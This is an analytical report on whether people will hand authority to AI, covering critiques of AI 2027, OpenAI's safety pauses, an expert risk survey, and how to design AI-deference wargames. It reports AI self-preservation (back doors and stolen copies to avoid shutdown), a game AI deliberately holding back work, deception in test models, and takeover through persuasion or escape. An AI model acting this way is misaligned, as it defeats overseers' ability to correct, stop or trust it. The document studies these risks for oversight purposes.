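Organisations might also be slow because AI is less useful than its test scores suggest. In his July 2026 critique of *AI 2040*, Ngo argues that people shown the benchmark scores of current AIs 10 or 20 years ago would probably have pictured a world in which AIs held enormous political power, had made far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or had at least decimated white-collar jobs. He wrote that none of this had happened. He thinks anyone who predicts a sudden jump in AI's power should explain why the next decade won't show the same gap between test scores and real-world effects.

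The other two examples still hold, but the scientific one is already out of date because AI has produced major results in mathematics and computer science, such as the 3-SAT algorithm that an internal Claude model found.

Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that AI had contributed more to economic growth. He counted the use of AI to speed up AI research inside laboratories as a real-world effect, probably the most important kind. He also admitted that his 2021 scenario had overestimated the effects of AI-powered persuasion. This matters for handovers because several steps in his group's later scenarios depend on AIs persuading leaders.

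AI revenue is a poor measure of how much authority people have handed over, since a bank can spend heavily on AI that only drafts its letters. The point about laboratories is stronger, because authority over code has shifted fastest there and outsiders would see few effects until the resulting models were released.

Another participant denied that there was much of a gap to explain, arguing that if people had known that AIs in mid-2026 would complete three-hour programming tasks 80% of the time, they would have predicted roughly the $100 billion a year that AI companies now earn from coding. The participant thought exam-style tests had misled everyone because fairly narrow systems could pass them. The reply was that today's systems aren't narrow by the standards of ten or twenty years ago. People had failed to imagine AI that was so broad and yet so far from taking over the world, and they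 could be making the same mistake about the next decade.

The cause of the gap matters more than its size. One of Ngo's three guesses is that AI relies on memory more than people do, and so does worse on unfamiliar tasks than its scores suggest. If so, officials have a good reason to keep unusual decisions for themselves. Treaty work is also very open-ended. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing difference between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for their evaluation.

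Ngo's favourite guess is that AIs may have trouble combining their work into larger achievements. Many brilliant people have worked in psychology for decades, yet other researchers could not replicate many of the field's findings. A ministry staffed by thousands of clever AIs could similarly achieve less than expected.

His remaining guess is that slow steps elsewhere hold back the fast ones. This would delay a handover at first but could make it more abrupt later. Suppose a decision has ten steps that each take a week, and AI learns to do nine of them almost instantly while a committee still takes a week over the tenth. The decision now takes about one week instead of ten, a modest gain for such a capable AI. But the committee's share of the delay has risen from a tenth to nearly all of it, so anyone who wants a much faster decision has to cut the committee's step.

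A slow start is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the process will be slow. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens similarly objects that gradual early effects don't mean AI will follow the same path as earlier technologies. Ngo himself doesn't expect the gap to last forever. His median guess is that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will matter about as much in world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does today. He calls that extremely rapid by historical standards.

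### Pulling back after bad signs

OpenAI twice paused some of its own work in late summer 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

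OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

The best evidence for the objection is that a company in a fierce commercial race delayed its most valuable work because of a warning, without waiting for a disaster. After 2026, a scenario in which no laboratory ever stops needs a stated reason why none does.

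But the two pauses lasted only about 25 days in total. Training resumed, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI had meanwhile cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It is reasonable to end a pause once it has fixed the problem, but these pauses delayed any handover of control by only a few weeks and left OpenAI with a better way to stop its models.

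They also did not involve any decision that people had already handed to an AI. OpenAI held back a model customers had never used, which is much easier than taking away one they rely on. And OpenAI was responding to signs its staff could see, so a misaligned AI that behaved perfectly in every test would have gone on sale in October.

A case closer to withdrawal came when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the company disabled them for every customer within hours. So a few people can withdraw an AI from all its users within hours. This is easier when one company runs the model and customers can fall back on another model or their own staff. A successor, Fable 5.2, is now publicly available.

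Alarm alone has achieved less. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, employees of an AI company posted gloomy messages about AI ending human life, and opinion pieces in major American newspapers called for action. In a discussion of *AI 2027*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even a first disaster might not be enough, since Covid-19 didn't lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The US did order a halt to federal funding for the riskiest research of this kind, but only in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

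Polls are an even weaker guide, because respondents don't have to act on their answers. In the survey of 448 developers, the typical respondent wanted to approve an AI's actions, yet by the summer of 2026 many users of Claude Code had stopped approving each one. These are different people, so nobody necessarily acted against their stated preference. Still, a designer who relied on the poll would have expected a much slower change.

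Laws that require a human decision have more force. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law generally lets people refuse to be subject to significant decisions made by a computer alone. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was in effect checking whether a person had exercised judgement rather than just signed off, which is the right test for deference. But someone has to bring a case, and a minister's satisfied colleagues lack the reason to do so that a refused borrower has.

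Governments also postpone such laws. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but an amendment in July 2026 delayed the duties for those systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The commitment on nuclear weapons is only political, and no court could enforce it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use these weapons.

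### Passive characters in AI 2027

Critics of *AI 2027* have complained that its people give up too easily. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls the story a house of improbable longshots, one of which is that humans would go down without a fight. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks a serious analysis would put a probability on each. To illustrate, he supposes that there are eight such conditions, each with a 5% chance and all independent:

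0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

or about four chances in 100 billion.

The request for probabilities is fair, but multiplying them assumes that people's passivity is independent of the other conditions. An AI that could outwit every security team would also be better at appearing trustworthy. The chance that officials would go along with such an AI might be 50%, even if it were 5% for an ordinary one. The product is also the probability of only one scenario, and people could lose control in many other ways. An exercise needs the chance that people would resist given the AI they face, which Marcus's illustration doesn't include.

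*Review: AI 2027*, in Inference Magazine, objects to how the scenario's leaders behave. They are "jubilant" when they think they can beat China, and the president nods along when the company's executives ask why they should stop while winning. The reviewer finds this extremely unrealistic, because great powers fear anything that upsets nuclear deterrence, including a lead of their own that might frighten a rival. The reviewer also objects that other countries have only minor roles. The review quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who criticizes the scenario for "burying leverage points for action".

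The reviewer would have found the story much scarier if everyone had behaved defensibly and things had still gone wrong. That is a good standard for any scenario about ceding control, and the later story with competing AIs comes closer to meeting it, since people in it take authority back. But the reviewer also finds it hard to say what a responsible leader should do, because every option has sensible arguments against it and responsible and irresponsible choices look alike from a distance. If so, real leaders could hand over power without noticing that they had been reckless.

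Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts more of the AI 2027 scenario but disputes its ending. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, quotes Buterin's arguments and answers them one by one. Buterin thinks people would use the same technological boom to protect themselves. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors against engineered diseases. He also thinks people should have their own AIs that run locally and are loyal to them.

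Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan of attack, and that a slower timetable would leave more time for it. He also conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, whose writers were under pressure to keep it short and simple. His main answer was that by the time people needed these defences, the company and the government would already trust a deceptive AI and rely on it to build them. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative in which the AIs fail even though leaders trust them, or to explain why leaders wouldn't trust them in the first place.

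In the comments, Tom Davidson pointed out that OpenBrain's staff don't want to die. They could ask the AI for the 50 most promising ways to defend humanity and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have reason to suspect the AI. Davidson doubted that a company would go to this much trouble and thought it might not work, but he was more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

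Kokotajlo compared OpenBrain's staff to the public today. Many people don't want AI companies to gain unaccountable power, and experts could easily list reforms that the companies aren't making. The companies carry on anyway, because nobody can prove that a missing reform shows bad intentions. Similarly, some employees would decide the AI was evil but couldn't convince enough of the others.

Lukas Finnveden answered that the result depends on who applies the pressure. A few non-profits can't move a company, but most of civil society and the US government together could, and a whole company facing its own AI is more like the second case. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few suspicious junior employees.

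So they disagree mainly about how far suspicion would spread among people with the power to act on it, and whether it would spread in time. The experiments on advice don't test this, because their participants decided alone. In 2026, OpenAI's suspicious staff persuaded the company to hold back a model, but they had test results to show their colleagues, while Kokotajlo's employees have only a feeling that something is missing.

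### What 272 experts said about loss of human agency

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to rate 24 dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates anonymously, see everyone else's estimates and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

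One risk was loss of human agency and autonomy. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. People may feel disempowered or lose mental abilities as a result. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

The experts didn't rank this risk among the five most severe, which included dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. It also wasn't among the five they most often named as a top concern. But they still considered it serious, and on average put the chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2030 at between 5% and 10%, assuming that governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

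This is a judgement about harm, not about how quickly people would delegate. Someone could arrive at an estimate of 8% by putting the chance that people will delegate key decisions at 80%, and the chance that doing so will end in catastrophe at 10%. Someone who reversed those two numbers would give the same estimate, even though they would accept the objection and the first person would reject it.

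The size of the estimates is also doubtful. Saeri and colleagues point out that their participants have no track record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The experts' written reasons are more helpful on speed. One expected loss of agency to be badly neglected for five years, which might be the only chance to avoid the worst cases. That expert thought society could come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that people couldn't "just turn it off" to find a fault. Another put most of the responsibility on users and their ability to think critically when they delegate. A third blamed developers, whose designs determine how much autonomy people keep before any user makes a choice. The change to Claude Code's default supports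 the third expert's view.

An expert commenting on the related risk of overreliance said that AI is so close to accurate that people gradually stop being suspicious of it. If so, people would pull back less readily as AI improves. The experiment with radiologists also suggests this.

### Where the objection holds

The objection is strongest where the law requires a human decision, many organisations have to agree and a mistake produces a visible victim, and weakest where a few people can hand over control by themselves. Nobody has yet faced the choice of whether to hand over the decisions that matter most in scenarios to an AI that was clearly better at making them than they were.

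| Kind of decision | The objection is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps in writing code | Weak | Heavy users loosened their checks within months, and a supplier changed the default in a day |
| Research inside an AI laboratory | Weak for code, untested for choosing experiments | The laboratory needs no outside buyer and few people have to agree |
| Following an AI's advice at level 1 | Weak | It requires no new law and leaves little trace |
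| Benefits, credit and visas | Strong in countries that require a human decision | People who lose out can go to court |
| Medical treatment | Fairly strong for formal authority, weaker for deference | Hospitals are cautious, but used the sepsis tool before outsiders had tested it |
| Releasing a model that failed its safety tests | Strong so far | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though it released a successor within months |
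| Withdrawing an AI that people depend on | Mostly untested | Anthropic disabled two models within hours, but under a government order |
| Choosing targets in a war | Weak up to level 2, untested above it | Maven cut planning from hours to minutes while people kept the final decision |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Untested | Leaders have promised human control, but no rival has yet automated |
| Treaties and national strategy | Untested | No government has had an adviser whose work it couldn't check |

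## Running the exercise: roles, rules and rulings

No government has yet had to decide whether an AI should manage its treaties or control its missiles, so players in games have come closest to making that choice. Their choices depend partly on rules they may hardly notice, such as who plays the AI and who decides whether its arguments succeed. Several designers and players have written about what went wrong in their games, and many of those faults would distort a measurement of how readily people defer to AI.

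### How the existing exercises work

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*. When Steven Adler, an AI researcher, took part, the group had about a dozen people. Two of them played the US president and the chief of staff, and another represented everyone who works on AI safety. A member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which AI advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. The players decided how their characters responded.

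Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Dice suit an exercise about deference because players can't know beforehand whether the AI deserves their trust. If the AI were always hostile, anyone who had played before would refuse all its advice.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has played in two of the project's exercises, each with a changed premise. In one, which resembled *AI 2040*, the US government was much more worried and competent than Kwa expects the real one to be, and led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans won easily by pausing. In the other, "Optimal China", China's government was the worried and competent one, everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

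Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. If the US doesn't get a pause, it can still expect to win the race, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China has much less to offer an American government that doesn't fear a takeover, and in this game it couldn't even win over Brazil. Kokotajlo thought China could have bargained more boldly, and wanted to try again. With only one game of each kind, the players' boldness or the AI's values could explain the results just as well as the premise.

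Intelligence Rising is an older game with stricter rules. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took nearly 200 hours in total. Two teams play the US and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among projects. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose. The facilitator then rules on all the choices at once, using dice and each team's budget and power scores.

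The Endgame, by D. Scott Phoenix, is far looser. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who played The Endgame in Berkeley, describes about 40 people, mostly in teams of three, making deals and announcing actions over three rounds. No budgets or other resources limited what they could do. The OpenAI team, for example, could release a new model simply by declaring that it had.

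| | AI Futures Project | Intelligence Rising | The Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | About a dozen | Usually 8 to 12 | About 40 |
| Length | Six hours or more | Four to five hours | 90 minutes |
| Who plays the AI | One player, with values set by chance | Nobody; dice decide whether it is safe | A team of three |
| What limits a move | The facilitator's judgement, sometimes dice | Two actions a turn, scores and dice | The game master's discretion |

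### Who plays

Most people who play these games already know a lot about AI. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included someone who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to. Such players may expect a takeover and refuse advice that a real minister would accept. According to one story about the AI Futures Project's games, the Western AI was once on the humans' side, but the other players didn't know. Whenever they tried to get more work out of it, the AI's player declared that it was holding back, and they were horrified because they assumed it was hostile. After the game, the player said the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition. (An AI that openly holds back would alarm a real government too, so their suspicion wasn't baseless.)

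But knowing the danger doesn't reliably make players careful. In Intelligence Rising, the company teams talked a lot about safety, yet no team in any of the games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

This is weaker evidence about real companies than it looks. The game has formal victory conditions, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues list among the rules relevant to the late rush, and teams often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn. A player who waits then may not get another chance to deploy it, and a player who deploys it never faces the consequences because the game ends. The facilitators also report that pausing earlier, before the most advanced AI existed, often led to better outcomes, so players were apparently willing to pause at some points, but not once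 they had that AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz saw a similar pull when he played the head of OpenAI in one of Kokotajlo's games at a conference in November 2024. The temptation to trust the AIs, and accept that everyone is doomed if they are misaligned, was even stronger than he had realised. In *AI #92* (2024), he concludes that everyone will delegate to AIs that merely appear helpful and aligned, because otherwise someone else will do so and win. His game ended well only because the dice had given the AIs almost ideal values. Nathan Labenz, another player at the conference, reports in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* that the US and China went to war in his simulation even though the AIs were fairly benign.

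Mowshowitz's conclusion is the competitive argument, which the players may have accepted before the game began. Jan Kulveit, who played the AIs in Mowshowitz's game, went on to write the paper on gradual disempowerment. A facilitator who wants to test the argument needs players who haven't already accepted it, such as people who have run a hospital or a tax office. The invitation can describe the session as an exercise in governing with AI advice, which is true and reveals less about the argument being tested. Mowshowitz wanted to see people from national security play, and had heard that the one time such a group did, the game was hopeful in key ways.

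Players also find some roles hard to act. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Yet Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*) that who holds power in the US tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game. An exercise that depends on a president's willingness to defer should therefore use several people in that role across different runs.

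### Courts, unions and voters

The Endgame had a team of three called "The Public". For two rounds they grumbled and worried. Then they launched some sort of coup against the US government, but the game never resolved the coup. They had no ordinary means of influence, such as a strike or a lawsuit, so they could either do almost nothing or try to overthrow the state. An earlier version had a European Union team, but its players found little to do.

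If a game has no courts or legislature, a president who wants an AI to decide benefit claims can just announce it, and a change that took the benefits agency 30 months happens in one turn. Intelligence Rising models these checks better. A US team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass an extra test that represents opposition in Congress, or win a contest that represents the company's legal challenge. An American election takes place every second turn, decided by dice rolls that factor in conditions such as unemployment and foreign interference.

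The same game shows how a designer can build in the opposite bias. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games and that policy was usually reactive. It is of some interest that players could have overcome this bias and mostly didn't, but the governments' slowness was partly built into the rules.

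*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests having many spectators play the public, with votes and small amounts of money, or having individual players lead labour or human rights groups. Having players lead groups is more practical with twelve people. The leaders' powers should be able to shrink during play, as they can in life. In *AGI Animals Wargame*, a September 2025 exercise played by 19 campaigners, mass mobilisation struggled under government crackdowns.

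### When the story starts

"Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence. If each round covers three months, players have three rounds before the AI can outthink them all. A law that takes a year to pass would take four rounds, so nobody could have resisted through legislation, however determined they were, and they would have had to rush even a treaty. RAND's exercises started even later, when the agents were already loose.

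A late start also removes the years of good advice that would *increase* deference by leading people to stop checking. A game that opens nine months before the end therefore exaggerates how much control people hand over in a panic and omits what they would hand over out of habit.

Two-year turns, as in Intelligence Rising, allow for elections and new laws, but they are too long for a crisis in which minutes matter. An exercise could instead start with two rounds of a year each, while the AI only advises, and then move to rounds of a month each. Players would then reach the crisis with a record of the AI's advice and of their own decisions about it, including any checks they have dropped.

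### Who plays the AI

Adler immediately noticed the main problem with playing the AI, writing "I'm not actually a superintelligence". The AI soon becomes cleverer than the person playing it. If its advice is only as good as that person's, the other players will spot mistakes and overrule it more often than they would overrule a real superhuman adviser.

People who play the AI also overlook strategies that a hostile AI might try. A critic of *AI 2027* asked why Agent-4 doesn't protect itself from shutdown, for example by planting a back door in the company's network or letting a rival steal a copy of it. One of the scenario's authors replied that these strategies were plausible, though some might be risky. He conceded that none had come up in the project's exercises, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The AIs' behaviour in these games also depends a lot on who plays them. In one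 exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build stronger successors because they doubted they could control them.

The role also needs a clear description. Some of The Endgame's players couldn't tell whether the AI team was a superintelligence with aims of its own or a group of criminals using powerful software. This matters because deferring to a superintelligence is quite different from being fooled by criminals.

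One reader of the megagame essay suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, since a crowd can think about more things at once than any player at the table. An easier solution is for the facilitator to decide before the session how each of the main options would turn out, and show the list only to the AI's player. The AI's advice about the game world is then better than anyone else's judgement. The facilitator can also plant a few wrong answers, as researchers do in experiments on advice, to see whether players catch them.

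The number of people playing AIs also matters. A reader of Kwa's account expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, arguing that operators' instructions shape an AI's aims as much as its training does. Kokotajlo replied that in that game, the five largest groups of AIs controlled something like 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so modelling one to four groups was a reasonable simplification. That may be enough for a game about a struggle over power, but a game about deference needs separate players for at least two AIs. If a minister asks a rival company's AI for a second opinion and the same person plays both AIs, the second opinion isn't independent.

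### Rulings on persuasion

Adjudication is the facilitator's ruling on what a player's move causes, made using judgement, a lookup table or dice. Most moves have real counterparts that can guide the ruling, but nobody knows how well a superhuman AI could persuade a president, and much of what happens in these games depends on that.

After "Optimal China", Kwa thought that AIs can in effect take over the world by persuasion early in the game, when they are very good at it but not yet superhuman. Past a certain point, every important character needs an AI adviser, and the AIs exploit any conflict among the humans. Even an AI that obeys its developer's written rules can become dangerous through persuasion, because the people it influences rewrite the rules to match its values. Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises, but thinks it may be wise to prepare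 for AIs that follow their rules but are highly persuasive.

Mowshowitz finds it absurd to think that humans are already close to the limit of persuasion. An AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then improve on them with unlimited time to think, close reading of every reaction, and rehearsals with simulated people. He admits that this argument persuaded hardly anyone. It is a decent argument that far better persuasion is possible, but it doesn't establish when AI would achieve it. In his own game, the outcome depended heavily on when abilities such as superhuman persuasion appeared. Their timing is therefore a premise of the exercise, which a facilitator can set by dice or change from run to run.

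The easiest and worst ruling is to let the AI's player simply declare that another character has been persuaded. The player says, "I convince the president to sign," and the facilitator agrees, since a superintelligence presumably could. The person playing the president then has to act on a belief without having been given a reason to hold it. What follows may still be worth playing out, but the facilitator, rather than the president's player, decided that the president would consent.

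The alternative is to require the AI's player to persuade the other players in conversation. This would understate the AI's influence if real AIs will be more persuasive than the person playing one. Facilitators can run the exercise once under each rule and report both results. If the president signs in both runs, persuasion hardly matters to the outcome. If the president signs only when the facilitator rules that the AI has been persuasive, the outcome depends on an ability that nobody has measured.

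Dice are a compromise, but a small chance adds up. Suppose the facilitator gives the AI a 20% chance of persuading the president each time it tries, which sounds modest and is within the range of rates at which people followed wrong advice in experiments. If the AI tries once in each of six rounds, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74

With a chance that looks cautious, the president therefore hands over the presidency in three games out of four. The rules should state whether the chance applies to each attempt or to the whole game, and whether a president who has refused once becomes harder to persuade.

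### Rulings at speed

The Endgame shows what happens when a game master has too little time. With 40 people in teams of three, there are about 13 teams. If each team makes one move in each of three rounds, the game master has to rule on 39 moves. If rulings take up half of the 90 minutes, that leaves about 70 seconds per move. That isn't long enough to work out whether a court would stop a government from putting AI in charge of its police, so one would expect gaps like the unresolved coup.

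More time helps less than one might hope. One participant thought they had learned about as much from The Endgame as from the AI Futures Project's longer game, which took over six hours. In both games, they felt limited by the game master's quick, improvised decisions and wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies. Gruetzemacher, however, told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten Intelligence Rising and that "it just doesn't work", though there is an abbreviated version that takes about three hours. People may well pick up the general lessons in 90 minutes, but measuring deference requires consistent rulings, so a facilitator who is short of time should cut the number of teams first.

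Some rulings are assumptions that everyone present shares. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, with well-known AI thinkers and former officials among the players. The AI went conspicuously rogue. The players shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very clever AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the group largely agreed that this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and that the humans had therefore lost.

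They may have been right. But the players had taken back control everywhere at once, which scenarios rarely allow, and they lost because of what they already believed about superintelligence. They had also unplugged every AI that might have helped them find the rogue one, and another group could have given that more or less weight. If players learn that taking back control never works, they will stop trying, and the next exercise will then seem to show that people give in.

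### What to write down

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had a form for facilitators to complete after each game, but they had forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Facilitators used it to record the main events and how prominent eleven themes had been. Their examples of these themes include espionage, military threats and competition for researchers, none of which would show whether the people or their AI had made a decision.

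They are frank about other limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and then reported on it. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly compared notes, so their impressions aren't independent. They also ruled differently on some matters, such as how safe an advanced AI turned out to be. Their players were mostly young, educated and well off, and lived in Europe or North America. Start-ups hardly feature in the game, though they have led much of the real innovation. The facilitators' view of how the game changed players' minds is only an impression too, although CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes surveys before and after play that could test it. (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.)

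Recording who holds authority takes less writing than recording the whole game. For each important decision, a player fills in a card with the choice they favoured before hearing from the AI, what the AI recommended, what they decided and why. The facilitator adds the AI's formal level of authority and its level in practice. A separate sheet lists every change to the AI's own rules and who first proposed it, because Kwa's example shows that an AI can gain power through such changes without moving up a level.

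Players may not admit in front of colleagues that they have stopped reading the AI's proposals, so a facilitator can secretly ask each committee member whether they checked the last recommendation. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator can do the same after the teams sign a treaty, asking each whether it will comply, and usually at least one powerful team defects.

With such records, most of the faults leave a trace.

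| Fault | How it shows in the record | Effect on measured deference |
|---|---|---|
| Players expect a takeover | They refuse good and bad advice about equally often, and the reason they give is that it came from an AI | Too low |
| A person plays a superior mind | They overrule the AI because of mistakes that a better adviser wouldn't have made | Too low |
| The story starts late | Lawsuits, laws and negotiations are still unfinished when the game ends | Too high under pressure, too low for habit |
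| Courts, unions and voters are missing | Authority rises in a single turn, with no objection from outside the team | Too high |
| The facilitator grants persuasion | A player changes sides, and the card gives no argument | Too high |

Exercises probably have another fault that makes deference to AI look too low. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that isn't found in reality. People playing the president for an afternoon want to make decisions, and would find it dull to let the AI make them. A real president, years into the job and with dozens of papers to read that day, might welcome the help.

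Designers can't count on errors in opposite directions to cancel out. Suppose suspicious players reject everything the AI proposes for five rounds, and in the sixth the facilitator rules that the AI has convinced them. The record would show a moderate average rate of deference, but that average would combine refusals that resulted from who was invited with a surrender that the facilitator imposed.

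### Rules that counter the faults

One player should represent institutional resistance. This player might speak for a court, a civil service union and the voters, each with a stated power, such as a lawsuit that delays a change by six months or a strike that lasts until the government negotiates. The player also needs reasons to accept a handover. Voters may want the shorter hospital queues that an AI promises, and a union may accept the AI in return for job guarantees. If the player's only task is to obstruct, the exercise will make handover look harder than it is.

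Every rise in authority should carry a penalty, and so should refusing one. The facilitator announces both penalties before anyone chooses. Intelligence Rising allows two policy actions a turn, and a rise in authority could use these up. Moving a decision from level 2 to level 3 might use one, to represent the legislation and retraining, and moving it to level 4 might use both. A team that refuses might respond to the next attack a round later than its rival. These penalties are guesses, so it is worth running the exercise again with the penalty for refusing halved. If everyone who delegated now keeps the decision, the first result came largely from the size of that penalty.

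Players who follow the AI's advice should write down why before the facilitator rules on the outcome. A sentence is enough, such as "I checked two of its figures", "it has been right all year", "we have no time" or "China has already done it". The first of these players checked the advice and so didn't defer. The other three deferred for reasons that need different remedies. More time would help the third player but not the second. Reasons written after the outcome is known are much less reliable, because knowing the outcome changes how people remember their reasoning.

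Every team should get at least one chance during the game to take back control, with odds the facilitator has set beforehand. In the Washington exercise, the rule might have been that a copy of the AI has a 20% chance of escaping in each month before the shutdown is complete. A one-month shutdown would then fail 20% of the time and a three-month shutdown 49% of the time, since 1 − 0.8³ is 0.488. Nobody knows the true figure, but players who had seen the assumed 20% early on could have spent money on a faster shutdown. Their willingness to pay for it would be evidence of how they saw the risk.

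Victory conditions need care too. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* considers having none, which would feel more scientific, but suggests that people need some way to win to enjoy a game. In an exercise about deference, telling players to win the race comes close to telling them to delegate. A role sheet can instead list several things the character cares about, such as re-election, the country's safety and an unfinished health reform, and leave the player to weigh them.

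### Language models as players

An experiment by League and Dawson suggests how much a player's objective matters. They had language models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. As long as the models set their own agendas, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its terms, the models used nuclear weapons. Earlier simulations by Kenneth Payne had ended in tactical nuclear use 95% of the time. Other analysts attribute such escalation to the models' training text, which contains many arguments for escalation, but League and Dawson suspect the games' objectives. They stress that they can't yet tell, partly because they ran each version only a few times.

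If "a few" means three, seeing no war in any of them is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 63%. Seeing none in 300 games would lower that limit to 1%. The main benefit of language models is that they make this many games possible, since nobody can assemble 300 committees. But 300 games with one model are like 300 games with the same group of friends. They show how that model behaves under those rules, and the rate for human leaders could be quite different.

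Models are particularly doubtful substitutes for the people who might defer to AI. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, compared an AI version of the US National Security Council with a human one in a crisis over Taiwan. The AI council made recommendations on nearly every angle, including evacuation plans and public communications, while the human council made large decisions on the issues it thought most pressing. Because a model can work through every detail without tiring, it would probably check too much and defer too little. Models also make things up, especially in long sessions, and sound confident when they do.

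AI players suit some other roles better. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an off-the-shelf AI played Russia against people from NATO countries. NSI gave it a weighted model of Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the limits on escalation, and the AI had to trade these off each turn instead of following a script. A facilitator could give an AI playing a legislature or a trade union similar weights and keep them the same in every run, which no human player could manage.

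The most promising role for a real AI system in an exercise is that of the AI adviser. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), from the CIA's journal, describes war games in which intelligence officers work with real AI assistants. IQT, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built the software for these games. Real assistants let the facilitator observe actual deference, such as a player pasting an answer into a report without reading it, rather than a player just saying "my minister trusts the AI." Today's assistants can't show how people would treat a superhuman one, but they can give better advice than a human player on many subjects. The facilitator can also plant errors in their advice and count how many the players miss.

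An AI can also do the facilitator's job. In Contrary Research's game, set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, five teams submit their decisions and an AI game master rules on all of them at once, without dice. This removes the queue that hampered The Endgame. But a language model then decides what a superhuman AI can do to people, and it may well follow the plot of the scenario it starts from. The human facilitator should rule on every fifth move before seeing the model's ruling, then compare the two.

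## A worked exercise, and how to read its results

A designer can work out much of a simple exercise with a calculator before anyone plays it. In the example below, a fictional government has an AI adviser that asks for more authority every three months. All the numbers in the set-up are invented.

### Six decisions and one rate

Six players are each responsible for one kind of government decision: laboratory research, security monitoring, procurement, intelligence assessment, military planning or weapons release. Every decision starts at level 1, where the AI only advises. The game lasts four turns of three months each. Each turn, the AI recommends raising every decision by one level, and the player responsible accepts with probability *p*. A decision that reaches level 4 stays there, because by then nobody can stop the AI in practice.

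The rate *p* is a rough proxy for deference, because a player who properly checks the AI's case and then agrees hasn't deferred. Before inviting players, the designer simulates them with dice, trying *p* at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

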